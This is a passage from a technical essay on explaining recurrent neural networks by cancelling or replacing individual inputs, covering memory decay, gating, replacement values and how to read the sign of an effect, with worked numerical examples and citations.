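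Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply the rule to M rather than to W and require every reservoir's spectral radius to be below a set limit, which is 0.9 for the digit classifier. In a linear reservoir at that limit, the trace of a pixel falls to about 5% over the 28 steps of one image column. Over fourteen columns it falls to roughly 10^−18 of its original size, which is below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. If the tanh reservoirs behave similarly, a classifier that used only the final state would barely depend on the left half of the image.

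### Potential memory

The same paper has a separate measure of how long a network retains its inputs, called potential memory. The analyst zeroes every input from a step T₀ on and counts the steps until the output comes within a tolerance ε of its resting value. (The printed formula subtracts the later time from T₀, which gives a negative number, but the text makes clear that the elapsed time is meant.)

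Barredo Arrieta and colleagues illustrate potential memory with ESNs that receive one sine wave and have to output another, shifted by 50 steps. With 5 neurons, the output returned to rest quickly. With 50 neurons it took about 20 steps, and with 500 it took only slightly longer, although the predictions became more precise. In three further tests, on an artificial series, battery readings and traffic counts, potential memory stopped changing once the reservoir was large enough. This may be because they fixed the spectral radius at 0.95 for every size. In the linear approximation, the spectral radius sets the slowest rate of decay, so adding neurons without changing the radius doesn't change that rate.

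Potential memory and cancellation can give very different results for the same network. In the tanh example with u(1) = 1, the state takes twelve steps of zero input to fall from 0.762 to within 0.05 of rest. But if u(2) = 3, the effect of cancelling u(1) is already far below 0.05 at the second step. Potential memory measures how long activity lasts under zero input, whereas cancellation measures how long one input has an effect given the inputs that actually followed it. Potential memory can also be too low if the output oscillates, because the count ends when the output first gets close to its resting value, even if it then moves away again.

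The authors call a long potential memory necessary for predictions that depend on distant inputs. That is reasonable for their artificial series, in which each value depends on inputs up to nine steps back. In the sine-wave task, however, a network can work out the current phase of the regular wave from a few recent values, so a memory of 20 steps can be enough for a shift of 50.

### Gated networks

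In an LSTM, the forget gates control how quickly the trace of an input decays. Starting from an empty cell and applying the cell equation repeatedly gives

c_t = Σ_s (f_{s+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_t) ⊙ i_s ⊙ z_s

where s runs over all steps up to t. Each step adds i_s ⊙ z_s to the cell, and every later forget gate scales it down. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of an entry remains after ten steps. If it drops to 0.1 at just one of those steps, about 4% remains.

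Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned the terms of this sum into importance scores for words. To test the scores, they built a simple classifier that searched for phrases that consistently scored highly for one class. On Yelp reviews, which averaged 160 words, this classifier reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Scores that ignored the later forget gates gave 81.2%, and gradient scores gave 65.0%. On single sentences from film reviews, including the forget gates did not improve accuracy (76.2% with them, 77.4% without). This fits the formula, since a word in a long review passes through many more forget gates.

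Murdoch and Szlam's sum uses the gates from the original run. Cancellation changes them. At step T, the new gates and the new candidate value depend only on h_{T−1} and the constants, so the cell usually still receives something. The altered cell then changes h_T, which in turn changes every gate at step T + 1, and so on. For any step t after T, the difference in the cell is

c′_t − c_t = f′_t ⊙ (c′_{t−1} − c_{t−1}) + (f′_t − f_t) ⊙ c_{t−1} + (i′_t ⊙ z′_t − i_t ⊙ z_t)

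The first term carries the earlier difference forward. The second comes from the changed forget gate, which keeps a different fraction of the cell's existing content. The third comes from the changed handling of the current input. Suppose an entry of the cell holds 10 from much earlier steps, and the cancelled input had added only 0.2. If the cancellation indirectly lowers the next forget gate from 0.9 to 0.8, the entry loses an extra 1.0 of the old content. Most of the effect then comes from losing older content that the cancelled input had helped to preserve.

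Some newer state space models, such as Mamba, also have input-dependent gates, but within one layer the gates don't depend on the previous state. A simplified layer is

x(t) = A(u(t)) x(t−1) + B(u(t)) u(t)

ŷ(t) = C(u(t)) x(t)

Cancelling u(T) changes A, B and C only at step T. The initial difference is

d(T) = [A(0) − A(u(T))] x(T−1) − B(u(T)) u(T)

Cancelling the input at step T changes the hidden state by d, partly because the layer keeps a different share of the old state and partly because it doesn't add the input. The layer's later gates don't change, so it then multiplies d by the same matrices A(u(T+1)), A(u(T+2)) and so on that it used in the original run. But full Mamba models stack many layers and mix neighbouring steps through a short convolution, so cancelling the input alters what the upper layers receive at later steps, which changes their gates.

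### Vanishing gradients and lasting effects

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how gradient scores in LSTMs change with lag. They used the absolute value of the gradient, known as saliency. It contains a product of derivatives, one for each step between the input and the prediction. They argue that the parts of each derivative that contain a recurrent weight matrix vanish over many steps if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, which leaves approximately

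∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} ≈ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t)) ⊙ f_t

All three factors are at most 1, so the product shrinks with every step. This derivation overestimates the decay because an LSTM also passes its cell forward directly. Along that path, each step multiplies the trace only by f_t. The other two factors apply only once, when the model computes its final output. With a forget gate of 0.99 and two other factors whose product is 0.5, about 60% of the trace remains in the cell after 50 steps. Applying all three factors at every step would leave about 5 × 10^−16.

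Their experiments nevertheless show a strong bias towards late inputs. They generated noise with 100 features over 100 steps, then added 1 to a block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. With the block between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the examples correctly, but the overlap between its saliency map and the block was 0.000 out of 1. With the block in the last 30 steps, the overlap was 0.019. (An LSTM trained with the block in the first 30 steps reached only 53.4% accuracy, so its map is weak evidence about saliency.) Their modified LSTM, which can draw directly on earlier inputs at every step, scored 0.124 with the middle block. This was the best map, and its low score suggests that the measure is harsh.

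A brain-imaging test gives clearer evidence that the gradients missed inputs that the LSTM used. The models had to identify what a person had been doing from a brain recording that ended with a rest period. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the standard LSTM's top-scoring features came from that period. Removing the 10% of features ranked highest by the standard LSTM's own saliency lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the 10% ranked highest by the modified network's saliency lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

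A network can depend on an early input even when the gradient with respect to that input has almost vanished. Suppose a network follows x(t) = tanh(3x(t−1) + u(t)), starting from 0, with a first input of 1 and zeros afterwards. The state rises to 0.995 and stays there. Ten steps after the input, the gradient is about 10^−15, because a slightly larger or smaller input would have led to the same resting value. But cancelling the input keeps the state at 0 throughout, an effect of −0.995. The LSTMs in Ismail and colleagues' tests may have stored their evidence similarly. Cancellation can detect this kind of memory, although the effects it measures also shrink when the network loses the information.

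### Free-running prediction

In free-running prediction, the model feeds its outputs back as inputs, so the difference between the runs travels through both the hidden state and the outputs. In a linear ESN whose readout uses only the hidden state, each step multiplies the difference by M + αW_in W_out,x instead of M.

If the forecast in the earlier example, x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + u(t), is 0.15 times the state and is fed back as the next input, the state is multiplied by 0.95 at each step instead of 0.8, and a cancellation effect takes 13.5 steps to halve instead of 3.1. If the forecast is 0.3 times the state, the factor is 1.1 and the effect grows without limit, even though it fades quickly when the reservoir receives recorded inputs.

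An analyst can also rerun the model with the outputs of the original run as fixed inputs. This isolates the removed input's effect through the hidden state, whereas feeding the altered outputs back into the model gives the total effect on the forecast. The two effects can differ, so it's important to report which one a table contains.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the total effect. When a network feeds its outputs back, setting one input to a new value changes the distribution of the later inputs, so they can't take the averages and covariances from the original data. They instead set the input to the new value in every training sequence, let the network generate what follows, and calculate the averages from the results. To limit the work, they consider only lags at which the derivatives of the output with respect to the input have a nonzero determinant. A gradient-based cutoff like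 this could exclude an input with a large and lasting effect, as the neuron that settled at 0.995 shows.

They applied their method to an LSTM trained on NASA flight recordings, for which the cutoff was about 20 seconds. On one flight, the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway. For the sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the method found strong effects from acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the flight data recorder's report. It found no such pattern on a normal flight, whereas integrated gradients gave similar maps for the two flights. But this compares only two flights, and agreement with the report doesn't establish that the scores describe the network accurately.

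Feedback causes the most trouble when the model has learned to imitate a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until they are as large as the normal variation of the series. In the equation x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), a standard example of chaos, small differences double at each step on average. Suppose a model reproduces this equation perfectly and runs on its own forecasts. If cancelling one input shifts the next forecast by 0.001, the altered forecast will be unrelated to the original after about ten steps. If cancelling another shifts it by 0.000001, the same happens after about twenty steps. From then on, the effects of the two inputs are equally large, although their immediate effects differed by a factor of a thousand.

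The rate of growth also depends on where in the series the cancellation falls. Singh and colleagues measure it over a limited time τ with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

(1/τ) ln(‖difference at the end‖ / ‖difference at the start‖)

In the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, small changes grow much faster from some starting points than from others. Two inputs that shift a model's next forecast equally can therefore have very different effects a few steps later if the system is more sensitive at one of those moments. If the model receives the recorded series at every step, rather than its own forecasts, and has the echo state property for that series, the effects die away, however chaotic the series is.

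## What counts as removing an input

A recurrent model needs an input at every step, so removing a reading means replacing it with another value. Cancellation replaces it with zero, and what zero means depends on the model and on how the analyst prepared the data. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead.

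### What zero stands for

Setting an input to zero comes closest to removing it in an ESN whose update has no constant term, where a reservoir at rest stays at rest. A reservoir in any other state usually still changes during the cancelled step, because the recurrent weights and the leak keep acting.

An LSTM's biases (its constant terms) also affect the cell when the input is zero. Suppose the input and the previous output are both zero, and the biases are 1 for the forget gate, 0 for the input gate and 0.5 for the candidate value. The cell keeps σ(1) = 73% of its content and gains σ(0) × tanh(0.5) = 0.23. Setting all the biases to zero wouldn't make the step neutral either, because the cell would lose half its content (σ(0) = 0.5).

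Analysts often standardise data before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A zero then stands for the mean. If the traffic sensor averages 400 vehicles an hour over the whole day, cancelling an 08:00 reading of 1,000 replaces it with 400. Cancelling a 03:00 reading of 20 also replaces it with 400, which raises the count by 380. Subtracting a separate mean for each hour of the day would avoid this.

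In raw counts, a zero at 08:00 means that no vehicles were counted, which suggests a closure or a broken sensor. For some quantities, such as temperature, the zero point is a convention. Suppose one model receives a temperature u in Celsius and predicts 2u, while another receives it in Fahrenheit and predicts 2(u − 32)/1.8. The two always agree, and at 20 °C (68 °F) both predict 40. Cancelling the input sets it to zero, which lowers the first prediction to 0 and the second to −35.6, because 0 °F is −17.8 °C. The effects are therefore −40 and −75.6, although the models differ only in their units.

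For a linear network with impulse response H(k), replacing u(T) with any value r gives the effect

e_r(T+k;T) = H(k)(r − u(T))

When r is the mean, this matches the attribution Janzing and colleagues derive for linear models, except for the sign. For a linear model, it is easy to convert effects from one replacement value to another, and the difference between two inputs' effects at the same lag doesn't depend on r. Neither holds in general for a nonlinear network, so the replacement value can change which of two inputs appears to matter more.

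A zero can also mean "missing" if the model has learned to treat it that way. Covert and colleagues distinguish this from using zero as an ordinary default value. Their example is INVASE, a feature-selection method whose model is trained with zeros in place of missing inputs. Cancelling a reading gives such a model the kind of input it was trained on, though a zero is ambiguous if the data also contain genuine zeros.

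In a language model, the zero vector lies in the same space as the word vectors, or embeddings, but usually no word has that vector, so the model's response to it is a by-product of training on other points. Models for knowledge tracing, which predict from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct, raise a similar problem. The records store a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so zeroing that number would turn correct answers into wrong ones and leave the wrong ones unchanged. In *Priority Guided Explanation for Knowledge Tracing with Dual Ranking and Similarity Consistency*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead replace the embedding of the whole interaction (the exercise, its topic and the answer) with the zero vector.

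### Inputs that are already zero

If u(T) is already zero, cancelling it has zero effect at every lag and on every output, however heavily the model relies on that input.

Images of handwritten digits usually have bright strokes on a black background whose pixels are all zero. The gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, and a good classifier probably uses them, but cancelling the pixels in those gaps can't show this because they are already zero. Cancelling larger blobs doesn't help, because only the stroke pixels inside a blob change. To test the gaps, the analyst would have to fill them with white. Similarly, if a model predicts a drought after thirty days without rain, the method assigns each of those days an effect of zero.

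Standardising the data only moves the problem to readings that equal the mean. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw because, they argue, an input that equals its mean contributes nothing to the prediction's deviation from the average. That correctly answers their question of why a prediction differs from the average one. A black pixel's zero effect also correctly answers how the prediction would change if the pixel were black, but it doesn't show that the pixel is irrelevant.

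*Null importance* (2026) has a definition that would show this. It defines the causal relevance of an input as the largest difference between the distributions of the outcome that result from setting the input to any two values:

R = sup over a, b of D(P(Y | do(u = a)), P(Y | do(u = b)))

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, and sup is the largest value over all pairs a and b. An input is causally irrelevant only if R = 0. The definition covers outcomes in general, including a model's prediction if we take that as Y. Cancellation then tests only one pair, the recorded value and zero, so it provides no test when the recorded value is already zero.

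### Leaving the step out

Omission deletes the step altogether, so it requires no replacement value. Kádár and colleagues give the example of shortening "the black dog is running" to "the dog is running". The network skips one update of its hidden state, so neither its biases nor its recurrent weights act at the missing step. But every later input arrives one step early.

Zeroing an input and omitting its time step can give effects of opposite sign. In the network x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + u(t), suppose the state is 10 before step T and the input at T is 1, so the next state is 9. Zeroing the input changes this to 8, an effect of −1, while omitting the step leaves the state at 10, an effect of +1. Omission removes the input's contribution of 1, but it also skips one step of decay in the contributions of earlier inputs, which adds 2.

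The change in timing from deleting an input can be harmless in text, where many sentences still read naturally without one of their words, but it is more serious when position carries meaning. If a network receives an image column by column from top to bottom, deleting one pixel shifts every later pixel up one place and moves the top pixel of each later column to the bottom of the previous column. A model of hourly traffic that has learned the daily cycle by counting steps would receive every reading after the deleted one an hour too early. The measured effect would include both the loss of one reading and the shift in all later ones.

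### Other replacement values

The table below shows what the model would receive at 08:00 under various methods, with invented readings of 700 at 07:00, 1,000 at 08:00 and 900 at 09:00. Any method that uses a single replacement value has a version of the already-zero problem.

| Method | Input at 08:00 | 08:00 reading that would always have zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing raw counts | 0 | 0 |
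| Mean over all hours | 400 | 400 |
| Repeating the previous reading | 700 | 700 |
| Prediction from earlier readings | 960 | 960 |
| Omission | 900 (the 09:00 reading) | – |
| Random noise | Any number in a chosen range | – |
| Reading from another day | 1,040, for example | – |

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, compared 0, 0.5 and the mean as constants for covering part of an input sequence. They trained one LSTM on handwritten digits and another on single heartbeats from 47 patients, which it sorted into four types with 80.3% accuracy. They slid a strip of constant value along each sequence and gave each step the sum of the correct class's scores from all the runs in which the strip didn't cover that step.

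On the digits, k = 0.5 gave something like a photographic negative of the image. This makes sense because 0.5 changes a black pixel as much as a white one, so the background can show an effect too. The best shape for the strip also depended on k. A block of 5 × 5 pixels worked best with k = 0.5, but with k = 0 it did worse than a run of five steps.

They preferred a method that learns which steps to remove. It gives each step a mask value m_t between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), replaces each input x_t with m_t x_t + k(1 − m_t), and adjusts the mask to minimize

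λ₁ Σ(1 − m_t) + λ₂ Σ|m_{t+1} − m_t| + s_c

where s_c is the model's score for the correct class on the masked sequence. The first term penalizes removing too much and the second penalizes ragged masks, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the strength of each penalty. The result is a small, smooth set of steps whose joint removal hurts the classification most. It has no time index for the prediction and no separate effect for each step, so it can't replace the table of effects.

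With k = 0, the learned masks covered most of the digits' strokes, which van der Westhuizen and Lasenby considered intuitively the best result. But if a background pixel has x_t = 0 and k = 0, the masked input is 0 whatever the value of m_t, so masking that pixel can't lower the score. Only the smoothness term could extend the mask beyond the strokes. The masks' agreement with intuition is therefore weak evidence that the LSTM ignored the background.

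The heartbeats are a better test because a filter had removed the slowest components of the signal, leaving its average near zero. For heartbeats triggered by a pacemaker, the learned mask marked the pacemaker's spike, while the sliding strip marked a later part of the beat. A cardiologist helped compare the results with medical theory, and the results matched it well. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also found that removing the steps marked by the mask lowered the class score more efficiently than removing those marked by the strip or by gradients, which is unsurprising because they had trained the mask to lower this score.

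A fixed replacement value can't reveal the effect of an input that already equals it. Random replacements avoid this problem, but the analyst has to average over many draws. In a linear network, the average effect equals the effect of inserting the mean of the draws, so the randomness only adds computation, but in a nonlinear network the two can differ. Uniform noise is the simplest choice, while drawing from the variable's recorded values keeps each replacement realistic on its own.

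When the analyst removes several steps together, it also matters whether the replacements fit one another. Covert and colleagues list some methods that take all the replacements from the same example and others that draw each one separately. Replacing a morning of traffic data with another day's morning keeps the rush-hour pattern, while drawing each hour from a different day might combine a holiday's 07:00 with a working day's 08:00.

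### Values from a generative model

To compute FIT scores, Tonekaboni and colleagues generate replacement values with a second recurrent network. They train it to predict the next set of measurements from all the earlier ones, as a multivariate normal distribution that includes the correlations between variables. For a hospital patient, it can generate a blood pressure that fits both the patient's history and the current heart rate.

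FIT uses these values differently from cancellation. To score the heart rate at time t, it keeps that reading and replaces the other measurements from the same hour with generated ones. Write p(t) for the model's prediction with all the data, p(t−1) for the prediction one step earlier, and p_S(t) for the average prediction when only the heart rate is new. The score is

I = KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) − KL(p(t) ‖ p_S(t))

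where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how much the prediction changed in the last step, and the second measures how much of the change the heart rate leaves unexplained. A score of zero means that the heart rate explains none of it. A negative score means that the new heart rate alone takes the prediction further from its final value.

One could also use such a generator for cancellation, by replacing u(T) with values predicted from u(1), …, u(T−1). The effect would then measure how much the reading added to what earlier readings already implied. If the generator expects 960 vehicles at 08:00 and 1,000 arrive, the effect is small even if the forecast relies almost entirely on the 08:00 reading. This is useful for finding when new information arrived, but it doesn't show which inputs the model uses. The result also depends on the quality of the generator.

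### Swapping an answer for its opposite

Some inputs have a natural opposite. In *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing via Response Influence-based Counterfactual Reasoning*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2023) measure the influence of a correct answer by changing it to a wrong one and recording how much this lowers the predicted probability of answering the next question correctly. For a wrong answer, they do the reverse.

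Flipping an answer isn't removal as Covert and colleagues define it, because they require the output after a removal to be the same whatever value the removed input had. Zeroing satisfies this, but a flipped answer still reveals the original. The flip compares two possible answers instead of comparing an answer with no answer. But a wrong answer is an ordinary input that the model has processed many times, and the comparison is easy to explain to a teacher.

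Cui and colleagues also change the rest of the record. Suppose a student answered five questions right, wrong, right, right and wrong, and the researchers flip the third answer to wrong. A student who got that question wrong presumably knew less, and might also have missed the first and fourth questions. The researchers therefore mark those two answers as "unknown", using a special code that is also used in the model's training. They keep the wrong answers, assuming that a weaker student would still have got them wrong.

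This makes the altered record more coherent, but the score no longer belongs to one answer. If a student has 20 correct answers, flipping one hides the other 19, and the fall in the prediction includes the loss of all that evidence. The scores may still help to rank the answers, because the same set of 20 is affected each time. Their sizes don't show what each answer contributed alone. (To save time, the final method works backwards. It flips an assumed answer to the next question and measures the change in the probability of each past answer.)

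### Unfamiliar inputs

A common objection to removing an input is that the altered sequence may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a traffic record with 700 vehicles at 07:00, none at 08:00 and 900 at 09:00 may never have occurred, so the model may not have learned to handle it sensibly.

The cancellation effect accurately describes how the model responds to the altered sequence, but using it to explain ordinary predictions is a problem. Suppose model A forecasts the same number of vehicles as it received in the last hour. Model B does the same for readings of 200 or more, but forecasts 500 after any lower reading. If every 08:00 reading in the data is above 200, the two models make identical forecasts for 09:00. Yet cancelling an 08:00 reading of 1,000 gives an effect of −1,000 for A and −500 for B, because the models respond differently to readings below 200, which never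 occur at that hour in the data.

This difference matters if the analyst wants to know how the model would respond to a broken sensor that sends zeros, but it is a distraction if the aim is to explain why the model forecast 1,000 vehicles on a normal day. Repeating the measurement with several replacement values is an easy check. In this example, replacing 1,000 with 800 gives −200 for both models.

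It's less clear how much realistic replacements help in practice. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared two versions of occlusion that differ only in whether the replacement is uniform noise or a value drawn from the variable's own records. On artificial data in which a spike in one variable changes the label, occlusion with recorded values scored 0.932 at picking out the decisive observation, compared with 0.894 for noise, where 1 is perfect. On data with hidden states that change over time, both versions scored below 0.03. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the noise version did slightly better. Removing the observations it ranked highest lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.028, compared with 0.023 for the version with recorded values.

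FIT scored 0.171 on the hidden-state data, far above both, but only 0.866 on the spikes. Its advantage on the hidden-state data may come from measuring changes from one step to the next rather than from its realistic replacements, because the correct answer in that data marks only the moments when the state changes.

Researchers also disagree about whether replacements should fit the remaining inputs. Covert and colleagues think they should. They argue that averaging over the values that are likely given the other inputs is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets the scores be interpreted in terms of information. Janzing and colleagues argue that replacements should ignore the other inputs, because otherwise an input can get credit merely because it is correlated with one the model uses.

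They illustrate this with a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal. When both are 1, a replacement for x₁ that must be consistent with x₂ is also 1, so removing the only input the model uses has no effect. One common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs. But it still gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1/4 each, even though the model does not use x₂. If replacements are instead drawn without regard to the other input, removing x₁ lowers the average prediction by 1/2 and removing x₂ does not change it.

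The example is relevant to recurrent models because neighbouring readings in a time series are often nearly identical. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to find out which readings a model uses, but their experiments add little to it. The team fitted linear models, some to smartphone recordings of human movement, and showed that ignoring the correlations came closer to the correct attributions. However, they defined the correct attribution as the weight times the input's distance from its mean, which already assumes their answer. Zeroing also ignores correlations, so it has the same advantage, but it produces less realistic sequences.

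### Later inputs held fixed

Cancellation leaves the inputs after step T at their recorded values, except in free-running prediction. In reality, those later inputs might have been different. If no vehicles had passed the sensor at 08:00, the road would probably have been closed, and the count at 09:00 would have changed too. An altered record with no vehicles at 08:00 and the original count at 09:00 therefore describes a very unlikely sequence of events.

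Janzing and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by distinguishing the features of the real object from the numbers the algorithm receives. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the numbers without changing the object. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features. The analyst can therefore compute the effect of changing an input without knowing how traffic at 08:00 affects traffic at 09:00.

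This reply is enough when the question is about the model, such as which reading produced a strange forecast or whether the model relies on a variable it shouldn't use. Cancellation also matches a sensor failure exactly if the system records missing values as zeros, because the road stays the same and only the number changes.

The reply isn't enough when someone wants to know what an intervention would do. The effect of cancelling the 08:00 reading doesn't predict what would happen if the city closed the road at 08:00. Predicting that would require a model of how traffic responds to closures, which could supply the later readings for the rerun, and the result would depend on how accurate that model is.

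The two questions are easy to confuse in knowledge tracing. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that students could use the ranking of their past exercises as a study plan, reviewing the most important one first. But the ranking describes how a model's prediction changes when parts of the record are removed. An exercise may rank highly because it reveals what a student knows, even if practicing it would do little to improve the next answer. Testing the plan would require an experiment with students.

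Cui and colleagues partly address the student's side of the question by hiding later answers that might have changed. They also hide earlier answers, because a wrong answer would cast doubt on what those answers indicated about the student's knowledge. That treats the flipped answer as new evidence about the student, whereas an intervention at one moment couldn't have changed earlier answers.

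## What the sign of an effect says

A cancellation effect is negative when replacing the recorded input with zero lowers the prediction, and positive when it raises the prediction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also interpret the sign as the direction in which changing the input moves the output. For a classifier, a negative effect means that cancellation lowered the probability of a given class.

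The sign of an effect on one output, at one time in one sequence, is not enough to establish that higher readings lead to higher forecasts or that a word is evidence for a class, though such conclusions may be true.

### Inputs above and below zero

Suppose a model multiplies a standardised input by 0.5, so a higher input always gives a higher prediction. Cancelling an input of 1 lowers it to zero and reduces the prediction by 0.5, so the effect is −0.5. Cancelling an input of −1 raises it to zero and increases the prediction by 0.5, so the effect is +0.5. The signs differ even though the model responds positively to the input in both cases.

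For a single number u, with everything else fixed, the effect is

e = −u × s

where s is the average slope of the prediction between 0 and u. Dividing the effect by −u recovers the slope, which is 0.5 for both inputs in the example. This doesn't work if u is zero, or if the analyst cancels a whole vector, because several numbers then change at once.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that integrated gradients has the same two factors, the distance from the baseline (the replacement value) to the input and the accumulated gradient. In their example, a classifier uses the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure, to separate healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. Researchers looking for signs of disease want to know whether a larger volume points towards health. But if the baseline is the average volume,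 a person with a small hippocampus gets a negative score for "healthy" and a person with a large one gets a positive score, even if the classifier treats volume identically in both.

Morasso and colleagues propose a baseline at the nearest realistic point where the classifier assigns both classes equal probability. With this baseline, the scores for the input's own class should all be positive. The sign then no longer distinguishes a large hippocampus from a small one, so they recommend examining the two factors separately.

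Changing the replacement value can also reverse a sign. If a model forecasts 0.9 times the latest count and the count is 300 vehicles, replacing it with zero lowers the forecast by 270, while replacing it with a mean of 400 raises the forecast by 90. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison in which integrated gradients gave most features of the same input a different sign with a zero baseline than with a mean baseline. It argues that this is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or claim that their scores are the only correct ones. That seems right, because the two baselines correspond to different questions, whether 300 vehicles is more than none and whether it is more than usual.

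Even the average slope may not show how the model responds to a small change. Suppose a crop model predicts a yield of w(3 − w) from the amount of water w, so that both drought and flooding reduce the yield. At w = 2 the predicted yield is 2, and cancelling the water lowers it to 0. The effect is negative and the average slope is positive, but slightly more water would lower the predicted yield.

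### Different signs at different lags

The effects of one cancelled step can have different signs at different lags, as in the earlier network with a recurrent weight of −0.8. Sign changes can also come from a sensible forecasting rule. Suppose a model has learned to extend the latest trend, so that it adds the last change to the last reading:

ŷ(t) = u(t) + [u(t) − u(t−1)] = 2u(t) − u(t−1)

Suppose a model forecasts the next reading by adding the latest change to the latest reading. After readings of 500 and 600, it forecasts 700. Cancelling the 600 (setting it to zero) lowers this forecast by 1,200, to −500, but raises the next one by 600. A higher reading raises the first forecast because it makes the latest increase larger, and lowers the second because it makes the following increase smaller. The sign of a reading's effect can therefore differ from one forecast to the next.

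In other networks, the sign is stable. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) approximates trained sentiment networks by linear systems around their fixed points, the hidden states that an update leaves unchanged. In these systems, one direction of the hidden state has an eigenvalue close to 1, so whatever a word adds in that direction barely fades and keeps its sign. Positive and negative words pushed the hidden state in opposite directions, neutral words had little effect, and it made little difference when a word arrived. But a word's immediate push can also have components in other directions, which the network doesn't reliably retain, so the effect at lag zero could still differ in sign from the lasting one.

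### Effects across classes

A class's probability may rise only because another's falls. In the invented example below, cancelling an input makes all three classes equally likely.

| Class | Raw score with the input | Raw score after cancellation | Probability with the input | Probability after cancellation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
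| C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | +0.24 |

C has a large positive effect even though the input does not change C's raw score, because cancelling the input removes B's advantage. A also has a positive effect, even though the input raises A's raw score, because the input raises B's score even more.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call an input like this a "weak positive contributor" to class A, and derive the exact condition for it. Let δ_c be the amount that the input adds to the raw score of class c, and let P′_c be the probability of that class after the input is gone. Removing the input raises the probability of class c if

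exp(δ_c) < Σ_{k≠c} [P′_k / (1 − P′_c)] exp(δ_k)

The right-hand side is a weighted average over the other classes, with more weight on more likely classes. For class A, the left-hand side is exp(1) = 2.72, and the right-hand side is the average of exp(2) and exp(0), which is 4.19. The input therefore lowers A's probability even though it raises A's raw score.

The sign of a raw-score effect can also mislead, because adding the same number to every class's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An input that adds 5 to every class would seem to support them all without affecting the classification. The difference between two classes' raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, avoids this problem because anything added to both scores drops out. In the table, cancellation raises A's score relative to B's by 1 and lowers it relative to C's by 1, so the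 input favours B over A and A over C. With only two classes, the effects on their probabilities are always equal and opposite, so one of them is enough.

### Different signs in different contexts

The effect of a word depends on the words around it. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not good" a 0.2 probability of being positive and "good" 0.9, so cancelling "not" has an effect of +0.7. If the same model gives "not bad" 0.6 and "bad" 0.1, cancelling "not" has an effect of −0.5. The sign changes because "not" has no sentiment of its own here and instead negates the word after it.

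Studies of sentiment suggest that a good model should behave this way, although negation isn't a simple reversal. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) found that most negators shifted the sentiment scores of positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points and those of negative words by 0.7 to 0.9. "Good" had a score of 0.556, so a typical shift would make it negative. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), negators tend to make positive words negative but negative words only less negative. Even if "not bad" is still mildly negative, "bad" alone is worse, so cancelling "not" should lower the predicted sentiment.

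Researchers disagree about whether context should affect the sign at all. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) applied several attribution methods to an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, including Li and colleagues' erasure method, which replaces a word's vector with zeros. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", erasure and the other existing methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, although a simple linear classifier ranked it among the most positive words. Across the data, in phrases of up to five words, these methods gave positive words inside negative phrases almost the same distribution of scores as negative words inside positive phrases.

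Murdoch and colleagues regard this as a failure. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's state into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They also took film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and replacement with zeros reached 0.58.

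The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn what sentiment the LSTM associates with a phrase. But if the question is how the prediction would change without "favorite", a negative score can be correct. "Used to be" turns praise into a complaint, and the complaint may be weaker without the praise. The sign of a cancellation score reflects the combined effect of the word's own contribution and its interactions with the rest of the sequence.

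### Changes in prediction and changes in error

A signed change in error means something different from a signed change in prediction. If the score is the error after cancellation minus the error before it, a positive value means the model did worse without the input. Covert and colleagues list two methods, occlusion and CXPlain, that set features to zero one at a time and differ only in what they record. Occlusion records the prediction, while CXPlain records the loss, a measure of error.

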